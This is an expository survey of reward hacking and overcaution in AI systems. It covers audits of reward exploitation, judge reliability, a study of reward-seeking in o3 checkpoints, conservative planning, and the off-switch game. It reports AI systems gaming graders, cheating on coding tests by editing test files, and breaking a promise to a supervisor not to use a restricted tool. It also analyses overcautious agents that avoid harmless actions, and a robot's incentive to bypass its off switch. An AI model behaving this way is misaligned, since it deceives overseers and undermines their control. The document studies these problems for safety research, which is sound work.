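| Health, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | missed |
| Health, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | missed |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | missed |
| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, set format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
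| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent found all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps. It compared early and late responses, so it was reconstructing what had happened more than giving an early warning. A developer would have little time to react, because in five of the six runs, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after exploitation began.

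The odds ratio gives earlier warning. It compares how common a feature is among successful and unsuccessful responses in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means that the feature tends to accompany success. Within each task, features with higher ratios became established sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with useful behavior. This evidence comes from only six runs, and developers can calculate the ratio only for features they already suspect.

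In practice, a second judge may reward the same exploit as the first. The policy trained on instruction-following tasks with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7% on a strict test of following instructions, while one trained without the bonus scored 33.3%. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares responses, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the other 8.5. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard would therefore have recorded an improvement. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploit happened to work on the Arena-Hard judge too.

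Held-out checks can add little to detection even when a program does the checking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems in which they could cheat by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the test files. Adding held-out tests improved detection only minimally, while an AI judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases.

### Signals inside the models

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, looked for exploitation in a reward model's internal representation of each response. They trained the reward model to keep what helps predict people's choices and discard the rest:

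$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

$X$ denotes the responses, $S$ their compressed representation, and $Y$ the human ranking. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Most responses that GPT-4 classed as overoptimized, for instance because they were repetitive or needlessly cautious, lay far from the original policy's responses in the compressed space.

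Miao and colleagues turned this into an index. They group the new policy's responses into clusters, multiply each cluster's size by the distance from its center to the nearest original response, and add up the results. When a policy trained against a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The index stayed much lower when the policy trained against the compressed reward model.

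Unlike KL divergence, this index should ignore changes that don't affect predicted preferences. But it has some delay and requires running the models on test prompts. It also works only with the compressed reward model, since outliers in a standard model's representation were only weakly related to overoptimization. Compression keeps any bias in the labels, such as a preference for confident answers, because the bias helps predict people's choices.

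*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) examines the policy's internals and finds that training on an exploitable reward strengthens a capability for internalizing the proxy before hacking becomes visible. It suggests measuring this capability as an early warning. The measure also tracked misaligned behavior outside the training tasks.

### Changing a response's surface

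A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it directly by changing a response's surface features while keeping its content the same, then scoring it again. Afrin and Shihab describe work by Akter and colleagues (2026) that uses such controlled changes to separate score gains due to exploitable features from those due to better content.

Suppose training raises a policy's average score by 2 points, and rewriting the new policy's lists as paragraphs lowers that average by 1.5 points. If the same rewriting doesn't change the old policy's scores, three quarters of the apparent gain came from the format. Developers can repeat the test on every checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) to catch the shortcut soon after it starts to raise scores.

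The test covers only the features that someone thinks to change. It also misses exploits in the content, such as the summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments that left out numbers.

### Agreement about prompts, not choices

Developers often check an AI judge by correlating its scores with trusted reference labels. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can mislead. The audit used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses per prompt. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100.

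The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many developers would accept. But choosing the top-scoring response captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random choice, a measure Landesberg calls "recovery". The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% by chance.

Overall correlation combines agreement across questions with agreement between answers to the same question. Suppose a judge gives both answers to an easy question 90 and both answers to a hard question 40. If the reference labels are also higher for the easy question, scores and labels correlate strongly across the four answers, even though the scores can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

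Landesberg separated these by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and labels. The correlation between what remained was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. These figures imply that the overall correlation breaks down roughly as

$$0.47 \;\approx\; \underbrace{0.53\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}}_{\text{between prompts: } 0.41} \;+\; \underbrace{0.27\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}}_{\text{within prompts: } 0.06}$$

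A judge that ranked the responses to each prompt at random could therefore still reach 0.41. Recalibrating the scores does not help, because it keeps the responses in the same order. When Landesberg tried it, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed.

Ties made the choices worse, because when responses tie for the top score, one is chosen at random. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and tied 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, while the reference labels tied only 16%.

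Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, also did better overall than within prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Landesberg had GPT-5 compare two responses directly to test whether the judge could detect differences that were lost in coarse scores. On 7,000 pairs, this cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, though the 61% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. Direct comparison got 78.5% right of the 3,662 pairs that the judge had previously tied and on which the labels showed a preference. But it did worse than separate scores in a stricter best-of-4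 test that compared every pair and accounted for the extra computation.

Landesberg also tested whether uncertainty could help identify which choices to send to a better judge. The gap between the top two scores was a weak guide. The width of a confidence interval, or disagreement between repeated judgments, did better, correlating at about 0.26 with the benefit of a second opinion. Using it captured 26% of the benefit of perfect targeting. The uncertainty was therefore partly decision-relevant, but using it missed most of the choices worth checking. The audit used a fixed judge and fixed responses, so it does not show how these figures would change as a policy trains.

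### What an audit of decisions should report

Whether the overall correlation is the right measure depends on the decision. Landesberg accepts it for comparing whole models across many prompts, which is similar to a developer tracking a policy's average quality over time. But best-of-n selection depends on the order of the responses to a single prompt, so an audit of it should report the within-prompt correlation and the share of ties, especially ties for first place.

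The candidates used to test a judge should be as similar to each other as those the system will choose among. Adding the deliberately bad response to Landesberg's main test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the other responses. In a pilot where all four candidates came from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact recovery figure is unreliable.

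An audit should also report regret, meaning the quality of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one. Recovery is a percentage, so it doesn't show how much quality is lost. If perfect selection would beat a random choice by 10 points, a recovery of 21% leaves an average regret of 7.9 points. If perfect selection would gain only 0.1 points, the same recovery leaves a regret too small to matter.

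Afrin and Shihab give a theoretical limit on regret when an ensemble's mean score selects among $K$ candidates. The chosen response scores at least as high as the truly best one, so its shortfall in quality can't exceed the difference between their errors. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le 2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the mean score's error, provided the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For the five highly correlated reward models in the earlier example, choosing among 32 responses, the limit is 4.8 points, while the expected loss of quality was 0.54. A limit this loose is a poor substitute for measuring regret on real choices.

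Measuring exploitation requires a check of quality that doesn't share the judge's errors. Afrin and Shihab call for two independent references, which are most credible if they work in different ways, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate judge. Landesberg's reference labels came with the dataset and are only a proxy for quality. Developers also need to repeat an audit on new checkpoints, because the policy's responses change during training.

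### Policies that side with the grader

An audit shows how a policy behaves when someone is scoring it. If the policy has learned to work out what its grader will reward, a good result may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking and measure it in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

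They could not simply tell the model what its grader preferred, because models sometimes recognize such a statement as a test. Instead, they fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a feature $f$ and a developer or user who wants the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The difference in behavior is the grader gap:

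$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants the opposite}$$

A positive gap means that the model's behavior shifts toward what the grader is described as rewarding. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run.

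Højmark and colleagues also found that the gap trended upward on average across 14 coding evaluations, where the documents concerned harmless style choices. The gap changed little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The strength of the trend varied by task, and all of these checkpoints come from one training run.

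To validate the measure, they applied it to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and to a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks. The average gap was 33 points for the original and 86 for the cheating version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the project, adds that a second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller change. Its creators had also judged that it learned to cheat less thoroughly.

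The proxy here is whatever the model believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave alike, so neither the proxy reward nor a held-out judge with the same preferences would distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. They warn that penalizing bad behavior found in an audit may only teach the model what its graders currently penalize.

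## Conservative planning and the cost of avoiding the unfamiliar

Audits find a flaw in the reward after a system has begun to exploit it. Conservative planning tries to prevent the damage by avoiding actions whose value is uncertain. But a planner that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids many harmless actions.

### Why expected reward ignores the spread

Suppose a robot doesn't know the correct reward function but has a probability for each candidate. In the simplest models, a plan $\xi$ has features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain, and each candidate reward is a set of weights $w$ on those features. The plan's expected reward is then

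$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[w^\top \phi(\xi)\big] = \mathbb{E}[w]^\top \phi(\xi)$$

A plan's expected score depends only on the average weights. If the robot can't learn more along the way, it will make the same plans whether it is certain that crossing gravel loses 2.5 points or thinks there is a 5% chance that it loses 50 points and a 95% chance that it loses none.

To make the spread count, a conservative planner can use the worst case across a sample of plausible reward functions $w_1, w_2, \dots$, or a penalty for uncertainty:

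$$\text{worst case: } \max_\xi \min_i\, w_i^\top \phi(\xi) \qquad\quad \text{penalized: } \max_\xi\; \mathbb{E}\big[w^\top \phi(\xi)\big] - \lambda \times \text{spread}$$

Suppose the robot meets 20 unfamiliar terrains, one of which is harmful. It loses 50 points if it crosses the harmful one and none if it crosses any of the others, but it can't tell them apart. It loses 6 points for each detour. It could instead ask a person about each terrain, losing 1 point each time, and then detour only around the harmful one.

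| Policy | Total cost if the harm is 50 | Total cost if the harm is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 50 | 500 |
| Always detour | 120 | 120 |
| Ask about every terrain | 26 | 26 |

With a harm of 50, a detour is worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds 6/50, or 12%, and here the chance is 5%. A worst-case planner still detours if its sample includes a reward function that makes the terrain harmful, so it loses 70 more points than a robot that always crosses. With a harm of 500, the threshold drops to 1.2% and always detouring beats always crossing by 380 points, even though the robot's uncertainty about which terrain is harmful hasn't changed.

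A robot that maximizes expected reward makes the better choice between crossing and detouring in both cases, without any penalty for uncertainty. If its beliefs are accurate, a penalty can only lower its average result. The argument for a penalty is that the beliefs may be wrong. Suppose the harm is 500 points and the robot puts its chance at 1% when it is really 5%. The robot expects to lose 5 points by crossing, so it crosses, but the true expected loss is 25. Under the robot's beliefs, the standard deviation of the loss is about 50 points, and a penalty of 3% of that would make it detour. If the robot gave the harm no chance, the standard deviation would be zero and no penalty based on it would help.

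The two methods also treat possible gains differently. Suppose crossing a terrain earns 0 points, with a 5% chance of finding gold worth 50. Crossing beats a detour whether or not the gold is there, so this uncertainty is decision-irrelevant. A worst-case planner crosses, because the lowest reward for crossing is 0. A planner that subtracts one standard deviation from the expected reward takes the detour, because it scores crossing at 2.5 − 10.9 = −8.4.

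### Inverse reward design

Where a robot is uncertain depends on how it forms its beliefs. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has in mind only places with grass, dirt and targets. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalize, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through it.

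Inverse reward design has the robot reason backward from the reward Alice wrote, $\tilde w$, to the rewards she might have meant. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behavior that is good by her true standards in the environment she had in mind. The robot plans in that training environment with Alice's reward and records the average features $\tilde\phi$ of its behavior. It then updates its belief in each candidate $w$:

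$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; P(w)\, \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the robot's confidence in Alice's skill as a designer, and $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. The training environment has no lava, so the lava feature is zero for every possible behavior, and changing the weight on lava changes neither the exponential nor $Z(w)$. The robot therefore becomes more certain about the weights on grass and dirt but stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. Some of the reward functions it samples will penalize lava heavily, so a worst-case plan goes around the lava.

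Calculating $Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it with a sample of rewards. Alternatively, they treated Alice's reward as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations of good behavior and applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behavior.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on grid maps in which 5% of the cells were lava and counted the runs that touched it. In one version, two sensors had always agreed in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava, while the robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognized. In harder versions, the robot saw only 50 raw numbers per cell, with no feature for lava. It still avoided lava when the designer's reward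 was a linear function of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the three known terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

The only new terrain in these tests was harmful, so the tests could not measure what the planner loses by avoiding unfamiliar terrain that is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner would avoid an unforeseen pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expected that the robot would do better to use its uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also depends on having a candidate reward close to the true one. If the features recorded terrain only as color values, probably no linear reward would be close.

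### Choosing a reference point

A worst-case planner needs more information than reward functions contain. Suppose the robot considers two reward functions. A new path is 3 points better than the familiar path under one and 1 point worse under the other. As with reward-model scores, only these differences are meaningful, so the robot has to choose a zero point for each function before it can compare worst cases.

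If the robot gives the familiar path a value of zero under both reward functions, the new path is worth 3 or −1. The new path's worst case is −1, so the robot takes the familiar one. If it instead gives the new path a value of zero, the familiar path is worth −3 or 1, and the robot takes the new one. The robot takes whichever path has the value zero, unless the other is better under every reward function.

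Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this problem in an appendix and compare three solutions. When the robot is very unsure, setting the value of the starting position to zero makes it stay put, while setting the value of its average training behavior to zero makes it fall back on that behavior. The third solution subtracts a smoothed maximum of the rewards available under each reward function, so a plan scores badly only if other plans would have been much better. This is close to minimizing worst-case regret. The training behavior worked best as a reference, probably because the test maps resembled the training map and usually offered a similar route.

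The choice of reference therefore builds a default action into the planner. A default of staying put is sensible on a lawn but dangerous in the middle of a road.

The planner also worked much better when it took the worst case separately at each step rather than over the whole route. A whole-route planner scores each route with the one sampled reward function that gives it the lowest total, and that function may not penalize every dangerous terrain. A step-by-step planner uses the lowest reward that any sampled function gives each step, so the resulting plan can be more pessimistic than any single function would justify.

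In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) compared worst-case planning with variance penalties while a simulated person answered questions about the reward. A mild penalty, the variance multiplied by 1, gave the best combination of low regret and low variance. But the robot took very safe routes that earned much less reward than an unpenalized planner's until the answers had nearly settled what the reward was. By then, the unpenalized planner was also choosing optimally. Some cautious robots stayed near the start.

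Liampas also warns that a large enough variance penalty could make a planner prefer a harmful action that it is certain about. For example, an action with an expected reward of 5 and a variance of 100 scores −95 after the mild penalty, so the planner would instead choose an action that is certain to lose 20.

### An agent that respects precedent

Inverse reward design needs a list of features and a set of candidate rewards. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that avoids new kinds of disaster without a definition of "bad". The agent starts with a large set of world-models that each predict observations and rewards, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 99%. It then finds each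 policy's lowest expected reward across the selected models and follows the policy for which this value is highest.

A mentor, who may be human, can act in the agent's place. To decide whether to defer, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the value of the mentor's policy under these models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible value.

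The safety guarantee concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. Consider a "doom model" $\mu_E$ that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, the doom model and the true model make identical predictions, so no observation can favor one over the other. If $\beta$ is high enough, the doom model stays among those the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that

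$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of the doom model. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999.

The proof doesn't depend on $E$ being harmful. This is the result's great strength, because developers don't have to foresee or describe a disaster, and the guarantee covers disasters that nobody would recognize at the time. But the proof applies equally to the first time the office assistant uses a green heading. A sufficiently pessimistic assistant would keep a model in which green headings end all reward. Its doubt about green headings is decision-relevant by its own beliefs, since ruling the model out could change what it does. That doubt comes entirely from how the set of models was built, with a doom model for every event in a broad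 class. The bound's protection against an event depends on the prior probability of the event's doom model, not on how bad the event would be.

The mentor reduces this loss. If the mentor uses a green heading and rewards continue, that refutes the doom model, and the agent can use green headings too. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls toward zero. The agent can even do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But as $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never does anything that the mentor would never do, including harmless improvements.

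These results assume that the true world is in the agent's set of models, and they give no limit on how long the learning takes. The agent would also be impractical to compute unless its models were very simple. The guarantee doesn't cover disasters that the mentor causes first.

### Counting only disagreement about harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that responds only to uncertainty about harm. Each theory of the world gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail blocks the action if this probability exceeds a limit under any plausible theory.

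Suppose ten theories are equally plausible, and one predicts a 40% chance of harm while the others predict none. The average is 4%, below a 5% limit, but the guardrail uses the highest estimate, 40%, so it blocks the action. If all ten predict no harm, the action passes, however much their other predictions differ.

To decide which theories are plausible, Bengio and colleagues rank them by their current probability. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If the true theory $\tau^*$ has prior probability $P(\tau^*)$ and $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at all times and for every action $a$:

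$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*, a) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \,\text{plausible}} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau, a)$$

The proof relies on the fact that, although misleading data can lower a true theory's probability, the chance that this probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. The true theory therefore probably stays in the plausible set, and when it does, the highest prediction in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

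The developer doesn't have to write down a safety rule, but some process has to supply information about harm, and the true theory has to be among the candidates. If no plausible theory connects deleting the folder with harm, the highest predicted probability of harm is zero, and the office assistant may delete it.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten actions and up to 25 rounds. Each action's average reward depended on its known features and on a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones. If a reward exceeded a threshold, an explosion ended the game, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. The agent initially assigned equal probability to all 1,024 possible vectors. With that prior, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005.

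With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, and sometimes earned less reward with more explosions. High values of $\alpha$ also usually made the guardrail underestimate the risk of actions whose true chance of harm was 50%. In this game, the guarantee was meaningful only at settings too cautious to be useful.

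Limiting the guardrail to harm doesn't remove excess caution, because simple theories can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from a harmless action. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest using a mentor to demonstrate safe behavior. The guardrail's decision also doesn't depend on an action's benefits, or on how severe an outcome is once it counts as harm. In the terrain example, a limit of 1% would block every crossing whether the harm was 50 or 500.

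### Uncertain predictions and uncertain values

Robots that learn from a fixed set of recorded data face a similar choice about which uncertainty to penalize. They can't test their model of the world by trying things out, so a planner may exploit the model's errors without ever finding out. Two methods respond by making uncertain actions look less attractive. Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced MOPO in 2020, and Yihao Sun and colleagues introduced MOBILE in 2023. In simplified form, for an ensemble of models $M_1, M_2, \dots$, their penalties on taking action $a$ in state $s$ are

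$$\text{MOPO: } \lambda \max_i \big\|\Sigma_i(s,a)\big\| \qquad\quad \text{MOBILE: } \lambda\, \mathrm{Std}_i\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M_i}\big[V(s')\big]\Big)$$

$\Sigma_i$ describes the spread of model $i$'s prediction of the next state. MOPO therefore penalizes uncertainty about any part of the next state, whether or not it affects future reward. MOBILE uses the current estimate $V$ of future reward to convert each model's prediction into a value, then penalizes only the disagreement between those values.

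Suppose the robot can't predict where loose pebbles will roll as it crosses a path, but every model predicts that it will cross safely. MOPO penalizes the crossing, while MOBILE does not. Now suppose the robot is beside a cliff, and the models make confident predictions of its position that differ by only two centimeters. If some predictions put the robot on the edge and others put it over, MOBILE's penalty is large, but MOPO's may be small.

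MOBILE's penalty is thus closer to measuring decision-relevant uncertainty, but it doesn't measure the value of information, because the models can disagree about an action's value even when they agree on which action is best. Sun and colleagues reported higher average scores for MOBILE than for MOPO on standard simulated-robot datasets. But like value-equivalent models, MOBILE does not account for any harm that the reward omits. MOPO might still penalize an action that causes such harm, if its models are uncertain about the part of the state that determines the harm.

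### Discounting uncertain rewards

For language models, this caution usually means penalizing disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured that disagreement in ten reward models with identical training setups. On reasoning prompts, the variance of the models' scores for the better answer averaged 4.71, but the variance of the gap between the better and the worse answer averaged only 0.09. On chat prompts, the figures were 4.22 and 2.37. A penalty based on the variance of raw scores would therefore penalize the reasoning answers slightly more than the chat answers, even though the models nearly agreed on how much better one reasoning answer was than the other.

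Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the probability that training leaves the policy no better than it was at the start. Their method replaces a response's score $R$ with

$$S = \frac{R - c}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the ensemble's scores for the response and $c$ is a weighted average score for the prompt. This treats uncertainty differently from a penalty. A penalty pushes the policy away from an uncertain response of average quality, while this formula gives the response a score of zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. If a response scores 2 points above average, training encourages it strongly when the variance is 1 and weakly when it is 4.

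They compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using a separate reward model as the true reward. As they let the policy move farther from its starting point, the risk rose from 28% to 64% with ordinary training and from 27% to 62% with a variance penalty, but stayed between 5% and 7% with their method. The improvement was much smaller for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which showed none at one of five settings.

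The theory behind the method assumes that the reward models' errors average out to zero, which excludes any error they all share. It also holds only for small changes to the policy. The ideal version uses the correlations between errors on different responses, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt has no effect. The practical version ignores those correlations, so such constants can still inflate $\sigma^2$. The definition of risk also treats a slight decline in quality the same as a disastrous one.

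Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, also divides by uncertainty. An action with estimated value $\mu$ gets the score

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha \sigma_m + \beta \sigma_h)}$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among an ensemble's value estimates and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among human ratings. Singha assumes that the average size of the error in the reward is at most some increasing function of these two quantities. In other words, large errors occur only where the ensemble or the raters disagree. Shared error violates this assumption.

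The formula also works only for positive values. When values are negative, the discount makes the robot less cautious. If crossing a terrain has an estimated value of −10 and uncertainty doubles the denominator, the score rises to −5, so the robot chooses the crossing over a detour with a known value of −6. Banerjee and colleagues avoid part of this problem by subtracting an average before dividing, but uncertainty still raises the score of a below-average response.

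Singha tested the method on grid maps with traps that looked rewarding but were harmful. On the largest map, discounting cut trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard learning method. However, the experiment built in the link between disagreement and error that the method assumes, because Singha made the simulated raters noisier at the traps. One rater's errors had a standard deviation of 1.0 there and 0.2 elsewhere. A version that used only the ensemble's disagreement still reduced trap visits on the smallest map from about 16 to 4, which is better evidence that discounting can help without that built-in link.

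The results are less clear about whether the agent did anything useful. On the smallest map its true return was −4.0, better than the standard method's −19.8 but far below the 10 points for reaching the goal. An agent that never reached the goal would also get −4.0 if it lost 0.1 on each of the 40 steps in the longest possible episode. The observed return of 9.1 suggests that the agent did reach the goal, but the paper gives the gap between the two returns as 3.2 when it should be 13.1.

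### Taking neither path

Caution can also stop an agent from finding the safe option. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) studied a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route earned more reward and usually had a low cost, but it carried a small chance of meeting a guard, which had a cost far above the safety limit. The long route earned less reward and had a fixed cost within the limit.

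An ordinary agent took the short route to the goal. A risk-averse agent, which limited the average cost of its worst outcomes instead of its overall average cost, should have taken the long one. When the guard appeared rarely enough, the risk-averse agent took neither route and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to cautious exploration. The agent overestimated the cost of the long route, so it avoided it and never collected the experience that would have corrected the estimate.

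Their solution uses two policies. The agent gathers experience with an exploratory policy that assumes high reward and low cost wherever its models disagree, while the policy it is learning stays risk-averse. With this change, the agent found the long route.

The agent's uncertainty about the long route was decision-relevant, and a few trips would have resolved it, but the penalty on uncertainty kept the agent from taking them. The robot that detours around all 20 terrains likewise never learns that 19 of them are harmless. It could learn this through optimistic exploration in a simulator, where crossing the harmful terrain does no real damage. On real ground, it would have to risk the crossing or ask someone who knows the terrain.

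## When uncertainty gives a machine reason to defer

A robot on unfamiliar ground could ask someone who knows the terrain, but a machine built to maximize reward needs a reason to wait for the answer and obey it. Uncertainty about what people want can provide that reason, but only if the machine is unsure whether its plan would do harm.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action and a person who can switch the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and the robot's only goal is to serve her. She knows $U$, but the robot has a probability distribution over it. The robot can bypass her and act at once, which is worth $U$, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

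A rational person allows the action if $U$ is positive and presses the switch if it is negative, so waiting is worth the larger of $U$ and 0. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose between acting and switching off on its current beliefs. The gain from deferring is therefore

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The robot's gain from deferring is a value of information, because the person's decision reveals whether the action's utility $U$ is positive or negative. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both signs. If the action has positive expected utility, the gain equals the probability that the action is harmful times the average harm if it is.

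| Robot's belief about $U$ | Mean | Standard deviation | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (90% chance) or −40 (10% chance) | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 2 or 62, with equal chance | 32 | 30 | 0 |
| Anything from −40 to 60, equally likely | 10 | 29 | 8 |
| Anything from −10 to 90, equally likely | 40 | 29 | 0.5 |

A robot has reason to defer to a person only when it is uncertain about the sign of $U$, the action's value to her. An action worth either 10 or −40 might do serious harm, and deferring lets her prevent it. An action worth either 2 or 62 has twice the standard deviation, but she would allow it either way, so the robot gains nothing by asking.

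The two ranges in the table come from an example about booking an expensive hotel. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts the example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and coauthor of the off-switch paper. Moving the range up by 30 points keeps its width the same but cuts the gain from 8 to 0.5, because harm becomes both less likely and less severe.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a more uncertain robot has a stronger incentive to keep its off switch. They show this for normally distributed beliefs, where widening the distribution always moves probability across zero. With a mean of 5, raising the standard deviation from 5 to 15 raises the gain from deferring from 0.4 to 3.8. The action worth 2 or 62 is a counterexample to the general claim, because both possible values are above zero and the robot gains nothing by deferring.

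Exaggerating a robot's uncertainty also makes the robot less useful. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot received a noisy signal of a customer's preferences and produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the signal justified. Extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to wait but made it produce less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

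### When people make mistakes

The robot's incentive to defer depends on the person's decision being a response to $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to defer to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the child is a poor judge of whether something has gone wrong, so the car should not offer the child an off switch.

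Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the model to any beliefs and any rate of human error. Suppose the action is good with probability $p_+$, for an average gain of $g$, and harmful with probability $p_-$, for an average loss of $l$. If the person judges good actions correctly with probability $r_+$ and harmful ones with probability $r_-$, deferring beats acting when

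$$p_-\, r_-\, l \;>\; p_+\,(1 - r_+)\, g$$

The left side is the harm she prevents, and the right side is the benefit she blocks by mistake.

Suppose she errs equally often in both directions. For the action worth 10 or −40, the robot should defer unless her error rate exceeds 31%. For the hotel worth between −10 and 90, the limit is 1.2%, as Neth also calculates. Both robots estimate a 10% chance of harm, and the hotel's value is more uncertain by standard deviation. The hotel's limit is still lower because deferring could prevent only a little harm and would risk losing a large benefit.

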